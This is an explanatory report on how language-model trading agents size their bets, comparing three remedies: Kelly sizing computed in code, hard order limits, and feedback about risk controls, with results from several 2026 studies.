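The only evidence on how contests change behaviour comes from people. Visitors to the website of Bell and colleagues' firm who played the market game against the language models, with a public leaderboard, used an average leverage of 30. Visitors who played alone averaged 25. Those playing against the models also used the maximum leverage on 10% of plays, compared with 6% for those playing alone. The two groups weren't random samples, and both played with pretend money, so the difference may have other causes.

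Luck makes such rankings even less useful. Barton and colleagues found that profits from identical copies of one set of instructions had a spread of about $3,500, and that an agent's rank in one period had almost no correlation (0.02) with its rank in the next.

Averaging final wealth over many runs reduces the effect of luck but still rewards variance, because it ranks agents as a risk-neutral investor (γ = 0) would. A better score is the average total log-return, or the certainty equivalent at the γ in the agents' instructions. Both penalize bankruptcy without limit when γ is 1 or more, which is reasonable when the owner's whole savings are at stake.

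### Sizing rules outside the model

The most direct remedy is to let the language model forecast and have ordinary code calculate the bet. In *Beyond Forecasting* (2026), a language model estimates the probability that a prediction-market contract will pay out, and a separate program stakes a quarter of the Kelly bet because the probability is only an estimate. If the estimate is right, quarter Kelly keeps about 44% of the maximum growth rate. On bets near even odds, the bankroll still grows over time, before costs, as long as the estimated edge is less than eight times the true one. With full Kelly, the limit is twice the true edge.

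The bet-sizing code has to run on every order without relying on the model to call it. The Kimi K2.5 agent had a correct Kelly function but didn't call it. The code can also apply the owner's γ and shrink the forecast towards the market's price, so the designer can check both reductions in one place. It can't detect a false edge by itself, and with forecasts as poor as those in the football benchmark, quarter Kelly only slows the losses.

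An experiment with shares suggests that a simple allocation rule scales return and drawdown by about the same factor. In *TRUSTTRADE*, Li, Gonsalves and colleagues (2026) had two models trade Apple, Google and Nvidia in early 2024, either holding all-or-nothing positions or partial ones. With partial positions, the average return fell from 29.6% to 12.5% and the worst drawdown from 12.1% to 5.0%. Both fell to about 42% of their earlier values, as they would if the agents had made the same trades at 42% of the size. Adding another language model as a risk manager brought no consistent benefit, so Li and colleagues dropped it.

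Limits on orders are a second safeguard, since they stop a bad bet whatever the reason for it. In *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents*, Xue (2026) had models divide money among 51 American shares and used a program to cut any order over its limits. GPT-5.5 repeatedly proposed putting 160% of its wealth into Alphabet's two classes of shares, and the program cut the pair to under 11%. The two classes move almost identically, but the model's reasoning justified each one separately and didn't account for the overlap.

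A limit doesn't improve the bets that stay below it, and it may reduce returns. Xue also ran two models for 52 weeks on an American share index, bitcoin and ether, with and without the limits. The limits made the worst drawdown slightly smaller (38% instead of 40% for one model, 28% instead of 32% for the other), but both models lost more money with them. One year of one price history isn't enough to tell whether the larger losses were bad luck.

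Barton and colleagues calculated what would have happened if every position had closed automatically after a 2% loss or a 4% gain. The average result would have improved by 0.39 percentage points per position, with about 60% of the improvement coming from avoided liquidations. None of the 16 exit rules they tried made the agents profitable. The safeguard also failed at times in live use. Over one 48-hour period, an error left 24 of 35 new positions without their protective orders, so the platform should place each trade and its protection as a single order. Barton and colleagues also recommend that the software scale leverage to volatility, but they haven't reported testing this.

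The third remedy is to tell the model what the risk controls did to its earlier orders and let it make the next decision. Xue compared accurate reports, false reports in the same format, and no reports, running each model once in each condition.

| Model | Return, accurate reports | Return, no reports | Exposure requested late in the run, accurate reports | Exposure requested late in the run, no reports |
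|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | −23.2% | −31.2% | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −30.8% | −24.6% | 0.61 | 1.01 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −12.5% | −30.6% | 1.07 | 1.02 |
| GLM-5 | −30.6% | −29.4% | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −16.9% | −26.6% | 0.99 | 1.17 |

With accurate reports, four of the five models asked for less exposure, but only Gemini asked for much less. Three models lost less money and two lost more. Gemini's smallest loss, 20.9%, came when its reports were false. Even without reports, every model reduced its requests over the year, by between 0.29 and 0.57, so the reports can't account for most of the decline. This feedback may help some models, but it is too unreliable to replace a limit on exposure.

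For an owner's money, sizing bets in code is therefore the first choice and hard limits on orders the second, with feedback as an optional extra. If a designer still wants the model to choose its own stakes, a simple test comes first, much like the one for trained agents. The designer fixes the forecasts, states γ as a number in the instructions, and checks that the stakes halve when γ doubles. If they don't, the instruction about the objective isn't determining the size of the bet, and a more carefully worded one may not either.
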